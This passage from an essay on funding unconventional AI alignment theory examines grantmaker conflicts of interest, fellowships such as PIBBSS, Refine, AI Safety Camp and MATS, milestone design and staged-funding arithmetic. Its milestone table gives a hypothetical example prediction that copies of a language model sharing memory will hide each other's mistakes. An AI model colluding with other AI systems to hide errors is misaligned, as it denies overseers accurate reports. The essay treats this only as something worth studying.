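Running a company with someone for two years, as Zhu disclosed having done, reveals far more about their competence and reliability than an interview does, but it may also make it hard to turn them down. Open Philanthropy acknowledges in its conflict-of-interest policy that its staff's personal connections provide useful context while creating real or apparent conflicts.

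In a small field, a strict conflict-of-interest rule would exclude many of the best-informed people. The LTFF's managers made a similar argument in *Request for Feedback*, a draft conflict-of-interest policy. They wanted relatively few conflicts to block a grant or make a manager withdraw completely, and they promised to disclose all relevant conflicts to partly compensate for this. A manager would have to withdraw if they were in a romantic relationship with an applicant or had been in one within the past year.

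Disclosing a conflict of interest lets donors discount a manager's recommendation, but it does not give them a second opinion. Withdrawing from the decision may not help much either if the other managers have no time to study the application and take their colleague's word for it. For the second deconfusion grant, the fund could have asked another manager to spend an hour with the applicant and write a separate paragraph. It did something similar in a later round for a grant that involved a conflict of interest.

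SFF's rules are stricter. A recommender who has to stand aside can answer questions but cannot fund the applicant. This may have mattered in the 2025 round, when Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who both lead MIRI, were two of the six recommenders on the main track. MIRI received $1.6 million, of which only $46,000 came from the main track and nearly all the rest from the Freedom track. These figures are consistent with both having stood aside, but they don't show why the other four gave so little.

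Rivalry between an adviser and an applicant is a less obvious conflict of interest than friendship. In 2026 Survival and Flourishing Corp, which helps to make the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, invited nine organisations that it had previously recommended for funding or worked with to comment on 30–35 proposed grants. According to the Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), it especially wanted input from groups active in the same area as the grant, to help it judge whether the risk of harm outweighed the benefits. Such groups may know the area best, but they may also compete with the applicant for money and staff. Their opinions are not binding. Speculators and recommenders usually see how many opinions were positive or negative but not who gave them, which helps advisers to be candid but makes a rival's opinion harder to spot.

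### Researchers nobody knows

Reliance on trusted people is hardest on applicants who have not met any. Over 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had first received a speculation grant. Nearly everyone who reached the recommenders had therefore already convinced a speculator, though this does not mean that most applicants do. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the speculators. Recommenders can add an application that has no speculation grant, but they rarely do.

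A lone researcher also needs a fiscal sponsor, a charity that agrees to receive the money for them. Manifund has a lower barrier, but plex thought applicants had to approach regrantors directly to be evaluated, which is easier for people who already know one.

The LTFF's early grants show the same pattern. In 2019 a forum user noticed that most of the independent safety researchers the LTFF had recently funded had little or no online presence, whereas the people the user would have funded were writing good posts on LessWrong. Habryka answered that few such writers had applied, and that some of the grantees had come through Zhu's networking. One of the LessWrong writers suggested that people may post online because they have no colleagues to discuss their ideas with, which would also leave them with nobody to ask for a reference.

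For applicants like these, a missing reference is weak evidence about the quality of the work. The fund can pay a suitable expert to assess a short extract without the author's name. SFF could also give a few speculators a separate budget for applicants whom none of the speculators knows, and avoid cutting it when the next recommenders disagree. Otherwise, a speculator who funds a stranger risks having less money for the next one.

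## Using fellowships to try out researchers from other fields

An unknown researcher can earn a reference by working for a few months with someone whose opinion funders trust. Several fellowship programmes pay people from other disciplines to work on a small alignment project, usually under a mentor, who can later tell a funder how they work. The mentor will have seen whether the researcher drops a bad idea once somebody points out the flaw, and whether they can explain their theory to someone outside their field. Funders can't judge either of these from a written proposal, which a chatbot may have written.

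Trials are also fairly cheap. In a funding request on Manifund, PIBBSS estimated that one more fellow would cost about $30,000 for three months. In 2019 the LTFF paid the same amount for each of the three deconfusion projects that Alex Zhu recommended, and he based those recommendations largely on conversations with the researchers.

Suppose a funder is considering 20 theorists, 2 of whom would do valuable work if given $100,000 a year for two years. The funder could fund all 20, or give each a $30,000 trial and then fund only those who pass.

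| | No trial | Good trial | Poor trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable researchers who pass | – | 75% | 50% |
| Other researchers who pass | – | 20% | 40% |
| Total cost | $4.0 million | $1.62 million | $2.24 million |
| Cost per valuable researcher funded | $2.0 million | $1.08 million | $2.24 million |

The good trial nearly halves the cost of each valuable researcher, although it loses one in four of them. The poor trial is worse than no trial. These pass rates are invented, and the sums ignore any research the fellows complete during the trial, but they show that the case for fellowships depends on whether a mentor can tell promising theorists from unpromising ones after only three months.

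### How PIBBSS chooses its fellows

A fellowship still has to reject most applicants before it can try them out. PIBBSS received 121 applications for its first cohort, in 2022. It invited about 60 applicants to do a work task and about 40 to interview, and ended up with 20 fellows, or about one applicant in six.

Dušan Nešić, PIBBSS's operations director, described how it selects fellows in a 2024 comment on *Why I funded PIBBSS*. People who know the programme well, including board members, alumni and past mentors, read CVs and letters of motivation. Applicants who pass do a work trial, which includes writing a research proposal. PIBBSS then interviews them, looks for a suitable mentor and makes its final choice. The proposal therefore serves as a sample of the applicant's thinking. If it handles alignment poorly, an interviewer can ask about it, and a mentor can replace the project with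 a better one.

The procedure has since moved further in that direction. For the cohort that began in November 2026, PIBBSS (2026) asked for a CV, a personal statement of 600–800 words and optional work samples. Applicants didn't need a project, because they would develop one during the interview rounds while PIBBSS matched them with a mentor. This suits a neuroscientist who has good ideas about brains but has never read an alignment paper, but is less suited to someone with a complete framework of their own, who may have to set it aside to find a mentor.

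PIBBSS also has an affiliate programme, which supports researchers for longer, at about $50,000 for six months. Lucas Teixeira, then its research director, said in the same discussion that PIBBSS designed the fellowship to have a wider spread between its best and worst results. Affiliates relied on Teixeira and a small in-house team for support, so PIBBSS matched its choice of affiliates more closely to that team's taste in research. It also looked for affiliates with a proven research record, often through word of mouth. For the fellowship, a committee shortlisted applicants and the mentors made the final decisions.

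A group of mentors with different tastes will choose a more varied cohort than one director would. Each mentor's choice works a little like a golden ticket, since an applicant needs only one enthusiastic mentor. Teixeira saw the fellowship largely as a way to bring talent into the field, and did not think its projects should be limited to what the director liked. A fellowship also wastes less money than an affiliate position if the researcher achieves nothing.

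### Three cohorts and what they produced

Of the 20 fellows in the first cohort, about five came from philosophy, four from physics and the study of complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and three from biology. The rest were economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. Six fellows had almost no previous exposure to AI risk. PIBBSS attracted few people from law, political theory or the other theoretical social sciences, which it considered a missed opportunity.

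| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Research experience | Mostly graduate level | About three years more on average | More senior again |
| Where they worked | Mostly remotely, with an optional office in Prague | Half remotely, half together in Prague | Three months together in London |
| Main additions | – | Project reports and a closing symposium | A dedicated programme director |

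PIBBSS judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 2022 fellows made interesting progress, but admitted that too little of it had become research that others could read. When a reader asked why the retrospective didn't link to the projects it praised, an organiser answered that many were unpublished. Some teams had sent papers to academic venues, some wanted to develop their ideas further, and some had mainly tried to inform their mentor's research. The organiser offered to discuss a more detailed evaluation privately with people assessing the projects. A funder could have accepted, but other readers had to rely on the organisers' opinion of their own programme.

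The mentors' answers are slightly more independent. Ten of the 14 filled in a survey. Six said the fellowship was a better use of their time than what they would otherwise have done, and two said it was equally good. But mentors can value a fellowship for reasons other than its research, such as meeting future collaborators.

About half of the projects concerned agent foundations, complex systems or digital minds, and roughly half of these gained momentum. Results were more uneven when fellows tried to apply their field to the foundations of current machine learning. Physicists and philosophers find questions in agent foundations much like those in their own disciplines, but applying evolutionary theory to neural network training requires learning a new vocabulary first. Most fellows who managed such projects already knew some machine learning.

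Fellows made progress most easily on projects whose relevance was least direct. PIBBSS described the impact of its more conceptual projects as mostly indirect, through better predictions of how AI will behave and better questions for later research. A funder that judged fellows only by their progress after three months would therefore tend to pick people whose work was furthest from real AI systems.

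According to Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić's *Retrospective* (2024), PIBBSS began requiring fellows in 2023 to write reports at the start, middle and end of the fellowship, covering their goal, plan, theory of change, progress and how the project might fail. The reports were meant to help fellows organise their work, but a funder can also compare the first with the last to see how a researcher's views changed, which a single proposal can't show. The organisers were considerably more excited about the output than they had been the year before, and 17 of the 18 fellows submitted written work.

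Martín Soto's project, one of the more theoretical, looked for an algorithm that would implement updateless decision theory under logical uncertainty. In this theory, agents follow the plan they would have chosen before learning where they are. Soto found an algorithm that had many of the properties he wanted but lacked some important ones, and he worked out which of the properties conflict. His mentor, Abram Demski, gave him a 20% chance of clearly surpassing everyone else in alignment, a hits-based judgement that Demski could hardly have made from a CV.

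Another fellow learned that methods from computational neuroscience do not carry over directly to language models, and that some may be of no use there. This result is valuable to funders too, because a $30,000 trial can show that an analogy fails before anyone spends ten times as much to find out.

The 2024 fellows were even more senior, and more of them worked on present-day AI systems. PIBBSS reports that six of eight mentors rated the outcome at least 7 out of 10, and that eight of nine were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again. Magdalena Wache finished a full paper on how causes at one level of description relate to causes at another. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics, extended results in singular learning theory and planned to keep working with researchers in that area. One mentor described a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper" on the inner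 workings of models, which is respectable but not the rare success a high-variance programme is meant to find.

The fellows' output seems to have improved each year, but it is hard to say why. PIBBSS chose more experienced people while also adding reports, shared offices and staff, and experienced researchers would probably have produced more finished work even under the old arrangements. The surveys asked different questions in different years, so their results can't show a trend.

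Favouring senior applicants also has drawbacks. In 2022 PIBBSS thought that academic incentives had led fellows to aim for papers when a quick forum post would have got them criticism sooner, and it planned to be more careful about accepting people with conflicting incentives. Late-stage doctoral students and professors usually face those incentives more than recent graduates do. A programme that relies more on established records also does less for unknown theorists, who most need a trial.

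The organisation has renamed itself Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt) but kept the PIBBSS name for the fellowship. The fellowship ran in London again in summer 2026, and its first winter cohort, of about 20 people, is in Cape Town until February 2027. By mid-2026 it had more than 73 alumni, about 50 of them from the three cohorts described here.

### Letting the researcher bring the idea

PIBBSS usually starts with a person and finds them a project. Refine, a three-month programme at the London alignment company Conjecture, tried in 2022 to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. According to Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, Refine's organiser, Adam Shimi, looked first for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", second for access to strange ideas, and third for an understanding of alignment. Participants spent two weeks on the history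 and philosophy of science and on how alignment researchers reason, then ten weeks producing ideas, getting feedback and writing.

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi concluded that none of the five participants had met the target. Two were pursuing their own ideas, though not radically new ones, and a third was still developing an agenda. The fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth felt they needed to learn more first. The group had written about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme.

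He blamed recruitment first. Refine had advertised on websites and chat servers used by effective altruists and rationalists, so it attracted people who were alike in many ways and had no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected harder for people who wanted to do conceptual work immediately, could handle the stress of independent research, had their own ideas, and could admit mistakes. He thought participants should also have spent more of the early weeks surveying the field and looking for gaps in existing accounts of alignment.

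Shimi also came to doubt the goal of training people to invent new agendas, because it leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to whoever comes next. He thought that might be reasonable with plenty of time, or for someone with no plan of their own, but he had a plan and preferred to work on it. Conjecture did not run a second cohort.

Zero out of five is weaker evidence against this design than it sounds, because even if each participant had an excellent 10% chance of producing a radically new agenda, five participants would produce none 59% of the time. Shimi also made his count only a few weeks after the programme ended. His point about recruitment doesn't depend on the count, and a funder can easily act on it. A programme that wants ideas from other disciplines has to advertise where people in those disciplines will see it.

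AI Safety Camp also lets researchers bring their own ideas, and asks much less of them at the start. Anyone with a project and some research experience can apply to lead a part-time online team. The camp judges applications first on their theory of change, which is how the project would make the world safer if it succeeded. The co-organiser who accepts most of the projects has said this is the only thing she filters hard for. The assumptions behind the theory have to be reasonable and consistent, but she does not have to share them. For the ninth edition, the organisers turned down only a third of proposals in one stream and a fifth in the other.

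The camp promises at least one call to everyone who applies on time, then gives them about four weeks to improve their proposal and judges only the improved version. This makes the application a short trial of how someone responds to criticism, which is one of the better ways to distinguish unusual work from crank work. Once the camp accepts a project, its lead recruits a team, so participants also decide which projects are worth their time. But they are mostly newcomers, and may be no better than the organisers at spotting an unproductive theory.

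Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated that the camp spends about $12,000–30,000 for each safety researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field. Arb looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps and found that 21 had first published on AI or AI safety after attending, not counting their camp projects. Eight of them, or 7.9% of the 101, had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields. From this and other evidence, Arb guessed that 5–10% of participants become researchers because of the camp.

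The rest is division. With 100 participants a year and a budget between $60,000 and $300,000, the cost per researcher is:

| | 5% become researchers | 10% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Budget of $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

The headline range comes from the two middle values. The full range is $6,000 to $60,000, and even that may be too narrow. The rate is based on only eight people out of 101, so allowing for chance alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. In a survey Arb ran, four of the 24 people who replied called the camp pivotal. If it was pivotal for nobody else among all 249 participants, the rate would be 1.6% and the cost per researcher would be about $38,000 to $190,000.

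The camp commissioned the assessment, and Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, also disclose that Arb's directors, including Yagudin, are alumni of the camp. Their arithmetic is easy to check, but it depends on a judgment about which eight careers the camp had changed. The assessment also did not try to measure the quality of anyone's research, so it shows a funder of outside agendas that the camp can bring people into the field cheaply, but not whether it finds good theorists.

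### Matching researchers to a mentor's field

MATS does roughly the opposite of Refine. It chooses established researchers as mentors, then looks for people who can help with their research. For winter 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors competed for participants, requesting 223 in total when MATS expected to have 80 places. MATS tries to choose mentors based on what experts with a range of views think of each research direction, so it has largely decided which research is relevant before it considers any applicants.

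The best description of how MATS selected people for summer 2026 is an unsigned analysis dated 10 May (MATS, 2026). It is very probably internal work, since whoever wrote it had access to MATS's application records and mentor evaluations and recommends changes for the next round. The recommendations may not be official policy.

About 2,200 people applied to MATS. In the first stage, they described their background and chose one or more tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. In the second stage, a language model scored the remaining applications against a rubric, and about 600 people advanced. They then applied to streams, each led by one or more mentors, who ranked their own applicants. MATS made about 120 offers, roughly one for every 18 applicants.

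On the empirical track, the second stage used this formula:

composite = 0.50 × (research skills × relevance) + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance depends on how closely the applicant's experience matches the streams they applied to. It is 1.0 for a direct match, 0.85 for an adjacent field and 0.60 for a distant one. Suppose an applicant scores 4 for research skills and 3 for each of the other two:

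| Applicant's experience | Relevance | Composite score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Adjacent field | 0.85 | 3.2 |
| Distant field | 0.60 | 2.7 |

The distant applicant ends up level with a specialist whose research skills score only 2.4. If the scale stopped at 5, even a perfect score for research would bring the distant applicant only to 3.0. Mathematical ability would also help little, because it makes up only a fifth of technical execution. One more point for mathematics adds 0.07 to the composite, while the discount subtracts 0.8.

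MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* (2026) calls these multipliers "essentially optimal", but the test behind that verdict was narrow. It covered 480 empirical applicants who had reached the final stage, and asked whether other multipliers would have better predicted which 65 of them a stream ranked. The improvement was never more than 0.01 on a measure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. That may mean the multipliers are right, or that changing them makes little difference to the prediction. The test also tried values for distant experience only between 0.4 and 0.7, so it never considered removing the discount. And it measured what mentors wanted, before anyone knew how the summer's fellows would perform. (Which parts of an application predicted performance in earlier cohorts is a question for a later section.)

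The same analysis suggests that the formula undervalues mathematicians. Fitting the weights to the streams' choices gave mathematics 23% of the total weight instead of 7%, and gave machine-learning engineering none.

It makes sense for MATS to mark down applicants from distant fields, because a mentor with a project under way and ten weeks to spend on it will usually get more help from somebody who knows the area. The formula applies only to the empirical track. Theory is a separate track, and MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?* (2026) describes a different rubric for the policy and governance tracks, with two relevance multipliers. Treating a rejection by MATS as a verdict on an outside agenda would be harmful, because the applicant may have lost 0.8 points for the experience that made their idea new, and possibly no mentor saw the application.

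An outside agenda can enter MATS more easily through its mentors. According to PIBBSS, Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who had worked on computational mechanics as a PIBBSS affiliate, was due to mentor MATS participants. Applicants to his stream with a background in computational mechanics would have been a direct match. The two programmes therefore work best in sequence, with PIBBSS helping a new approach find its first researchers and MATS supplying more once the approach has a mentor.

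### What three months cannot show

Theory can take years to produce anything an outsider would recognise as a result. Suppose a sound agenda has a 10% chance of producing its first such result in any three-month period, and an unsound one has a 2% chance of producing something that looks just as good. Suppose also that a funder initially thinks an agenda has a 10% chance of being sound.

| What the funder sees | Probability that the agenda is sound |
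|---|---|
| A result within three months | 36% |
| No result after three months | 9.3% |
| No result after two years | 5.3% |

An early result is strong evidence that an agenda is sound, but nine out of ten sound agendas would not have one, so a trial without a result should hardly change the funder's mind. If the funder drops everyone who has no result after three months, it will keep the fast projects and lose most of the slow ones, whatever their value. Fellows who know this will choose questions they can answer in a summer.

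Deconfusion research is especially easy to misjudge at the fellowship stage. If MIRI's work on logical uncertainty had been a fellowship project that ended just before logical induction was developed, it would have produced two modest papers and an unsolved problem.

Funders would do better to use the trial to judge the researcher. Three months is long enough to see whether someone's definitions get sharper, whether they look for cases that would break their theory, and whether they can say what they would do next and why. These observations are better evidence of future progress than of relevance to alignment. A PIBBSS mentor can help judge relevance, because the mentor knows alignment and the fellow knows the other field, a combination funders rarely find in one person. But mentors choose fellows whose projects interest them, and few will report that their own summer's work was irrelevant.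 A funder could ask a second alignment researcher, who had no part in the match, to read the final report and talk to the fellow for an hour.

Fellows also have colleagues, deadlines and weekly check-ins, and may do much worse alone on a two-year grant. But a programme that requires three months of full-time work in London or Cape Town will miss good researchers who have children, teaching duties or a job they can't leave, and a fellow may have a poor summer only because the project was a bad match.

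Some programmes offer a longer trial. PrincInt and the Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto, advertised two-year postdoctoral positions in 2026 on the mathematics of understanding AI systems, including methods from physics and geometry. Two years gives a theorist time to abandon a first idea and develop a second. The salary alone comes to between 140,000 and 180,000 Canadian dollars, several times the cost of a three-month fellowship. A funder would therefore want some evidence about the person first, which a good fellowship can supply.

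## Setting milestones and deciding on renewal

A funder that gives a theorist a longer grant needs a way to tell, before the money runs out, whether the theory is making progress. It can set milestones, which are results or events agreed in advance. The researcher should be able to reach a good milestone in a year or two, but would struggle to reach it without real progress.

### What a funder can ask of theory

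Suppose a theoretical biologist wants to explain when several AI systems begin to act as one agent. A funder could ask for any of these:

| Milestone | Example | What it would show | How to meet it without progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise definition | A test for whether a group counts as one agent | Other people can apply the concept | Restate the intuition in symbols, or let every group qualify |
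| Proved special case | A theorem about two simple learning programs | The definition supports reasoning | Pick a case where the theorem follows trivially from the definition |
| Worked toy model | A simulation in which separate programs merge into one agent | The proposed mechanism is possible | Build the conclusion into the rules, or report only the settings that work |
| Prediction about a real system | Copies of a language model with a shared memory will hide each other's mistakes | The theory applies outside its own assumptions | Predict something vague, or something everyone already expects |
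| Usable write-up | A guide that lets another expert analyse a new group | The ideas work without their author in the room | Write a clear survey of known results |
| Condition for giving up | Stop if the definition still can't tell an ant colony from a crowd after a year | The researcher knows what would count against the theory | Choose a condition that could never occur |

A definition can take most of the work, even though it may look like the least of these milestones. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis describes a theorem that was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding concepts that made it easy to express. Before seeing a definition, the reviewer can choose test cases to check it against, such as an ant colony, a stock market and two chatbots with opposite instructions.

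Similar precautions work for the other milestones. For a special case, the reviewer can ask which assumption it depends on and what happens without that assumption. For a toy model, the reviewer can pick the settings. A prediction is more informative if someone who doubts the theory writes down a different one first. The funder can give the write-up to an expert who has never met the author, along with a problem the write-up does not solve. A condition for giving up needs a date and a named person who will judge whether it has been met.

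Only the prediction is much evidence of relevance, and only if the real system resembles the advanced AI the funder is worried about. The forum essay *Agent foundations* explains why the field has no standard of its own to use instead. Mathematicians ask whether a theorem follows from its axioms, which need not describe anything real, and scientists ask whether a theory predicts new observations. Agent foundations fits neither model well.

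Researchers can also meet milestones with work they have already done. Good Science Project's *Three thoughts on "high-risk" research* quotes a biologist whose group worked on the structure of RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. The NIH supported that work only once its success was clear. The biologist says scientists work around this by spending some of the money for safe projects on new ideas, then using the results to win the next grant. A funder can discourage this by asking for a list of unpublished results at the start and by stating that some of the money is for ideas outside the plan.

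### What a theorem is worth in 2026

According to siddevic, in *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, getting a proof past peer review used to serve as a "stamp" on a researcher's credentials, even if the theorem was a minor variation on a known one. AI can now prove many such variations on the first attempt.

It can also prove much harder things. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, the proof-checking language. Nobody could read all of it, but the organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and a day later had "full confidence" in the result.

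Machine-checked proofs make it much easier for a funder to establish that a result is correct. One of the reviewers Open Philanthropy hired in 2016 found gaps in a MIRI proof. If MIRI had supplied a machine-checked version, that reviewer could have spent the time judging whether the theorem mattered. Insisting on the check is still worthwhile. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers with AI-generated results in October 2026, and according to Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* it has already retracted some because of mistakes.

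A proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. It does not check whether the code defines "agent" as the biologist intends. Such a mismatch is a small concern for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians stated precisely long ago, but an outside agenda usually comes with new definitions, and the checker would not catch a mistake in them. The funder should pay an expert to read the definitions and the statement, which may fill only a few pages.

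The same theorem is now weaker evidence that an agenda is sound. Suppose 60% of sound agendas and 10% of unsound ones used to produce a proved special case within a year. Such a theorem would have raised an agenda's chance of being sound from 10% to 40%. If AI lifts the two rates to 95% and 80%, it raises that chance only to about 12%. The real rates depend partly on who has access to the best systems. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that the computer scientist Vaishnavi Sundararajan doubts ordinary academics will have access, since companies spend millions of dollars' worth of computing and energy on these proofs. A reviewer should therefore ask which system the applicant used, and for how long.

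Understanding remains scarce. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a certified answer from an intelligible proof, which mathematicians can understand and build on. They also point out that mathematicians develop concepts and ask new questions, as well as solving problems. A proof that takes AI hours to produce may take people years to absorb, according to Mint's *Zero-sum game?*. Alignment funders therefore have a reason to give more weight to the definition, the choice of question and the usable write-up. Ryan Kidd suggested another reason in the discussion of *Why I funded PIBBSS*. If AI systems end up doing much of the alignment research, existing work in agent foundations could help people evaluate those systems' output.

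AI also makes a new kind of milestone practical. A theorist could submit ten precise conjectures, and the funder could pay for an AI system to spend a few weeks trying to prove or refute them. A theorist whose conjectures keep failing would find out in a month rather than several years, although conjectures that survive could still be irrelevant to alignment.

### Ammann's case for feedback loops

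In the discussion of Kidd's grant, PIBBSS co-founder Nora Ammann argued that theoretical work needs contact with real systems. Without it, she wrote, theorists are badly placed to know what to work on next, or whether they are making progress at all. She had seen many intriguing ideas lead to nothing tangible because no feedback loop had forced researchers to turn abstract notions into something they could test or use.

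She did not want funders to drop every theory that lacked such a test. She thought finding one was a main way for the theory to progress. PIBBSS also began to include some experimental machine learning in its fellowship. Ammann favoured having about 10–15% of the cohort do this work, and would have started to worry about the programme's character above 20%.

Ammann also proposed idea readiness levels, adapted from engineering's technology readiness levels. ISED's *Annex A*, a Canadian government guide, describes the first three engineering levels as observing basic principles, formulating an application, and reaching a first proof of concept. Imperial College London's *Technology Readiness Levels* describes levels 5 to 7 as basic validation in a relevant environment, a prototype demonstration there, and a demonstration in an operational environment. Ammann thought there was almost nowhere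 to test ideas at levels 1–3 quickly, and wanted PIBBSS to bring them to levels 5–7. By then an idea has usually entered the wider discussion and has some legible evidence behind it, so other funders can judge it.

She did not define each level for ideas, but a funder could use the milestones above to do so. Level 2 might be a definition that handles the test cases, level 3 a special case or toy model, level 5 a successful prediction, and level 7 use by an independent group. This would stop a reviewer from rejecting a level 2 idea for lacking level 6 evidence, and would give the researcher an obvious next step.

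The scale suits technology better than deconfusion research. In deconfusion research, discovering that a definition is hopeless may be the best result of the year, yet it would send the idea back to level 1. Ammann's example of success is also a fairly easy case. She credited PIBBSS with helping Adam Shai and his colleagues develop their computational mechanics agenda, but noted that their ideas were already relatively mature.

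### Whether Darwin, Carnot or Shannon would have passed

Lucas Teixeira of PIBBSS went further than Ammann, preferring research that gets immediate feedback from current deep learning systems over the classical agent foundations route from philosophy to mathematics to engineering.

Adam Scholl objected that this would exclude the people a programme for new ideas most wants. Scholl believed that most work that founded a new paradigm involved empirical feedback, but that this feedback often looked nothing like the accepted science and engineering of its day. Scholl found it hard to imagine Charles Darwin, Sadi Carnot (founder of the theory of heat engines) or Claude Shannon (founder of information theory) saying they depended on immediate feedback from present-day systems, and asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted them.

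Teixeira agreed that new paradigms usually have empirical feedback and that its form changes as the paradigm develops, and suspected that the remaining disagreement was mainly over how illegible that feedback had been to earlier practitioners. Teixeira opposed the view that researchers who cannot yet study superintelligence must spend a long time on philosophy before doing any empirical work. Teixeira would also be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had gained nothing from the industry around them.

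The history supports Teixeira on that last point. Carnot wrote about steam engines, Shannon worked at a telephone company's laboratory, and Darwin bred pigeons and questioned other breeders. But Scholl is right about the word "immediate". Darwin took about twenty years to publish his theory of natural selection, and other scientists largely ignored Carnot's 1824 book for a decade. Shannon proved that nearly error-free communication was possible but didn't show how to build practical codes to achieve it.

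How well Shannon, Carnot and Darwin would have done depends on the milestone. Shannon could have delivered definitions and theorems on time. Carnot had an idealised engine and a limit on the efficiency of real ones, but he might have failed a test that required another expert to use his work within two years. Darwin would have missed most two-year deadlines, though a reviewer who read his notebooks could have seen that he was testing his ideas.

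All three are also famous because they succeeded, so they can't show how often theorists with slow feedback fail, and Ammann had seen many fail. Carnot had another advantage over alignment theorists, because he could study the steam engines his theory described. Teixeira accepts that current AI systems are only proxies for the ones that worry people. A reasonable funder would require some feedback loop and ask how long each cycle takes, but would not require it to involve a neural network, because proofs, counterexamples and data from other fields can also show a theorist that an idea is wrong.

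### Free rein or milestone contracts

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) provides the best-known evidence for giving scientists freedom. It compares investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the NIH. The institute appointed scientists for five years, let them change direction and tolerated early failure, while the NIH scientists faced shorter review cycles, deliverables set in advance and less forgiving renewals. The Hughes investigators published about 39% more papers, and 96% more papers among the top 1% by citations. They also published more papers that were poorly cited and were more likely to change research direction.

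More hits and more flops are consistent with hits-based giving. But Hughes appointments also brought more money, and the institute picks people it expects to excel. The researchers could only partly correct for this selection by adjusting the comparison group.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) tried to separate the effects of grant size and length by asking American professors how a hypothetical grant, with both set at random, would change their research. Only tenured professors said longer grants would make them more willing to take risks. Making a grant 15–30% larger or longer changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points, and the average professor would give up only about $50,000 of funding for an extra year. These are stated intentions, and professors usually have a salary and other grants. An independent theorist who relies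 on the grant for living expenses may value extra time much more, but lacks the job security that seemed to make longer grants encourage risk-taking.

At the other extreme is ARPA-E, the US agency for risky energy technology, which negotiates technical milestones with each team and reviews progress every quarter. Staff rate projects green if they are on track, yellow if they have missed milestones but can recover, and red if they have missed major ones and may not recover. The National Academies' *ARPA-E’s Internal Operations* examined 440 completed projects:

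- At least 45% had a milestone added or deleted along the way.
- The agency ended 25 early, or about 6%.
- About a third of red ratings improved by the next quarter.
- On average, the agency extended projects by half a year and raised their budgets by $0.2 million, on awards averaging $2.3 million.

Even a demanding milestone contract involves a lot of renegotiation. When a team misses a target, staff ask what it learned and may then move, replace or drop the target. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that staff responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose time or budget was cut produced fewer short-term results than others that ended up a similar size. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management lets an agency take more risk at the start. But there was no comparison group under different terms, so we can't tell how much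 the reviews themselves improved the research.

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018), by four researchers who took part in that assessment, argues that the ARPA model needs a mission with measurable goals. One ARPA-E programme, for example, funded only storage technologies that could plausibly reach $100 per kilowatt-hour. They think the model suits basic research badly because sub-goals there are hard to define, and they doubt it would work for a goal such as understanding the human brain. Most deconfusion research would also lack measurable goals, though a project to formalise a known argument in Lean might have them.

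A funder considering an unknown theorist with a vague concept should start with a small grant. It does not have enough confidence in the theorist to make an unrestricted grant, or in any measure of progress to write a milestone contract.

### Paying in stages

Suppose a funder has 50 agendas that would each cost $200,000, and only one is good. Funding them all costs $10 million. Instead, the funder could give each a $20,000 pilot, then pay the remaining $180,000 only to those that pass. If the pilot passes 80% of good agendas and 10% of bad ones, the sums are:

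- The pilots cost 50 × $20,000 = $1 million.
- On average, 0.8 good agendas and 4.9 bad ones pass, or 5.7 in total.
- The second stage costs 5.7 × $180,000, or about $1.03 million.
- The total is about $2.03 million for 0.8 good agendas, or $2.5 million per good agenda funded.

That is a quarter of the cost of funding everything, but the saving depends on how much the pilot reveals:

| Good agendas that pass | Bad agendas that pass | Total cost | Cost per good agenda funded |
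|---|---|---|---|
| No pilot | No pilot | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 80% | 10% | $2.0 million | $2.5 million |
| 60% | 30% | $3.8 million | $6.3 million |
| 20% | 10% | $1.9 million | $9.6 million |
| 50% | 50% | $5.5 million | $11.0 million |

If a funder demands a theorem within a few months from theories that take years to develop, its pilot could easily pass only 20% of good agendas. The pilot would look strict because it would still reject 90% of bad agendas, but it would save almost no money per good agenda. A pilot that chose agendas by coin toss would be worse than no pilot.

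Staging also risks losing the only good agenda, which this measure doesn't count. That risk is 20% even with the best pilot in the table. Funding everything would remove it for an extra $8 million, which is worth paying only if a good agenda is worth at least $40 million to the funder.

More checkpoints increase the risk of losing a good agenda. If the funder pays $60,000 after the pilot and the last $120,000 only after a second, equally accurate and independent review, the cost per good agenda falls slightly, to $2.3 million, but the chance of losing the good one rises from 20% to 36%. Quarterly go/no-go decisions would be a poor way to fund slow theory, although quarterly conversations might be useful.

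### Deciding on renewal

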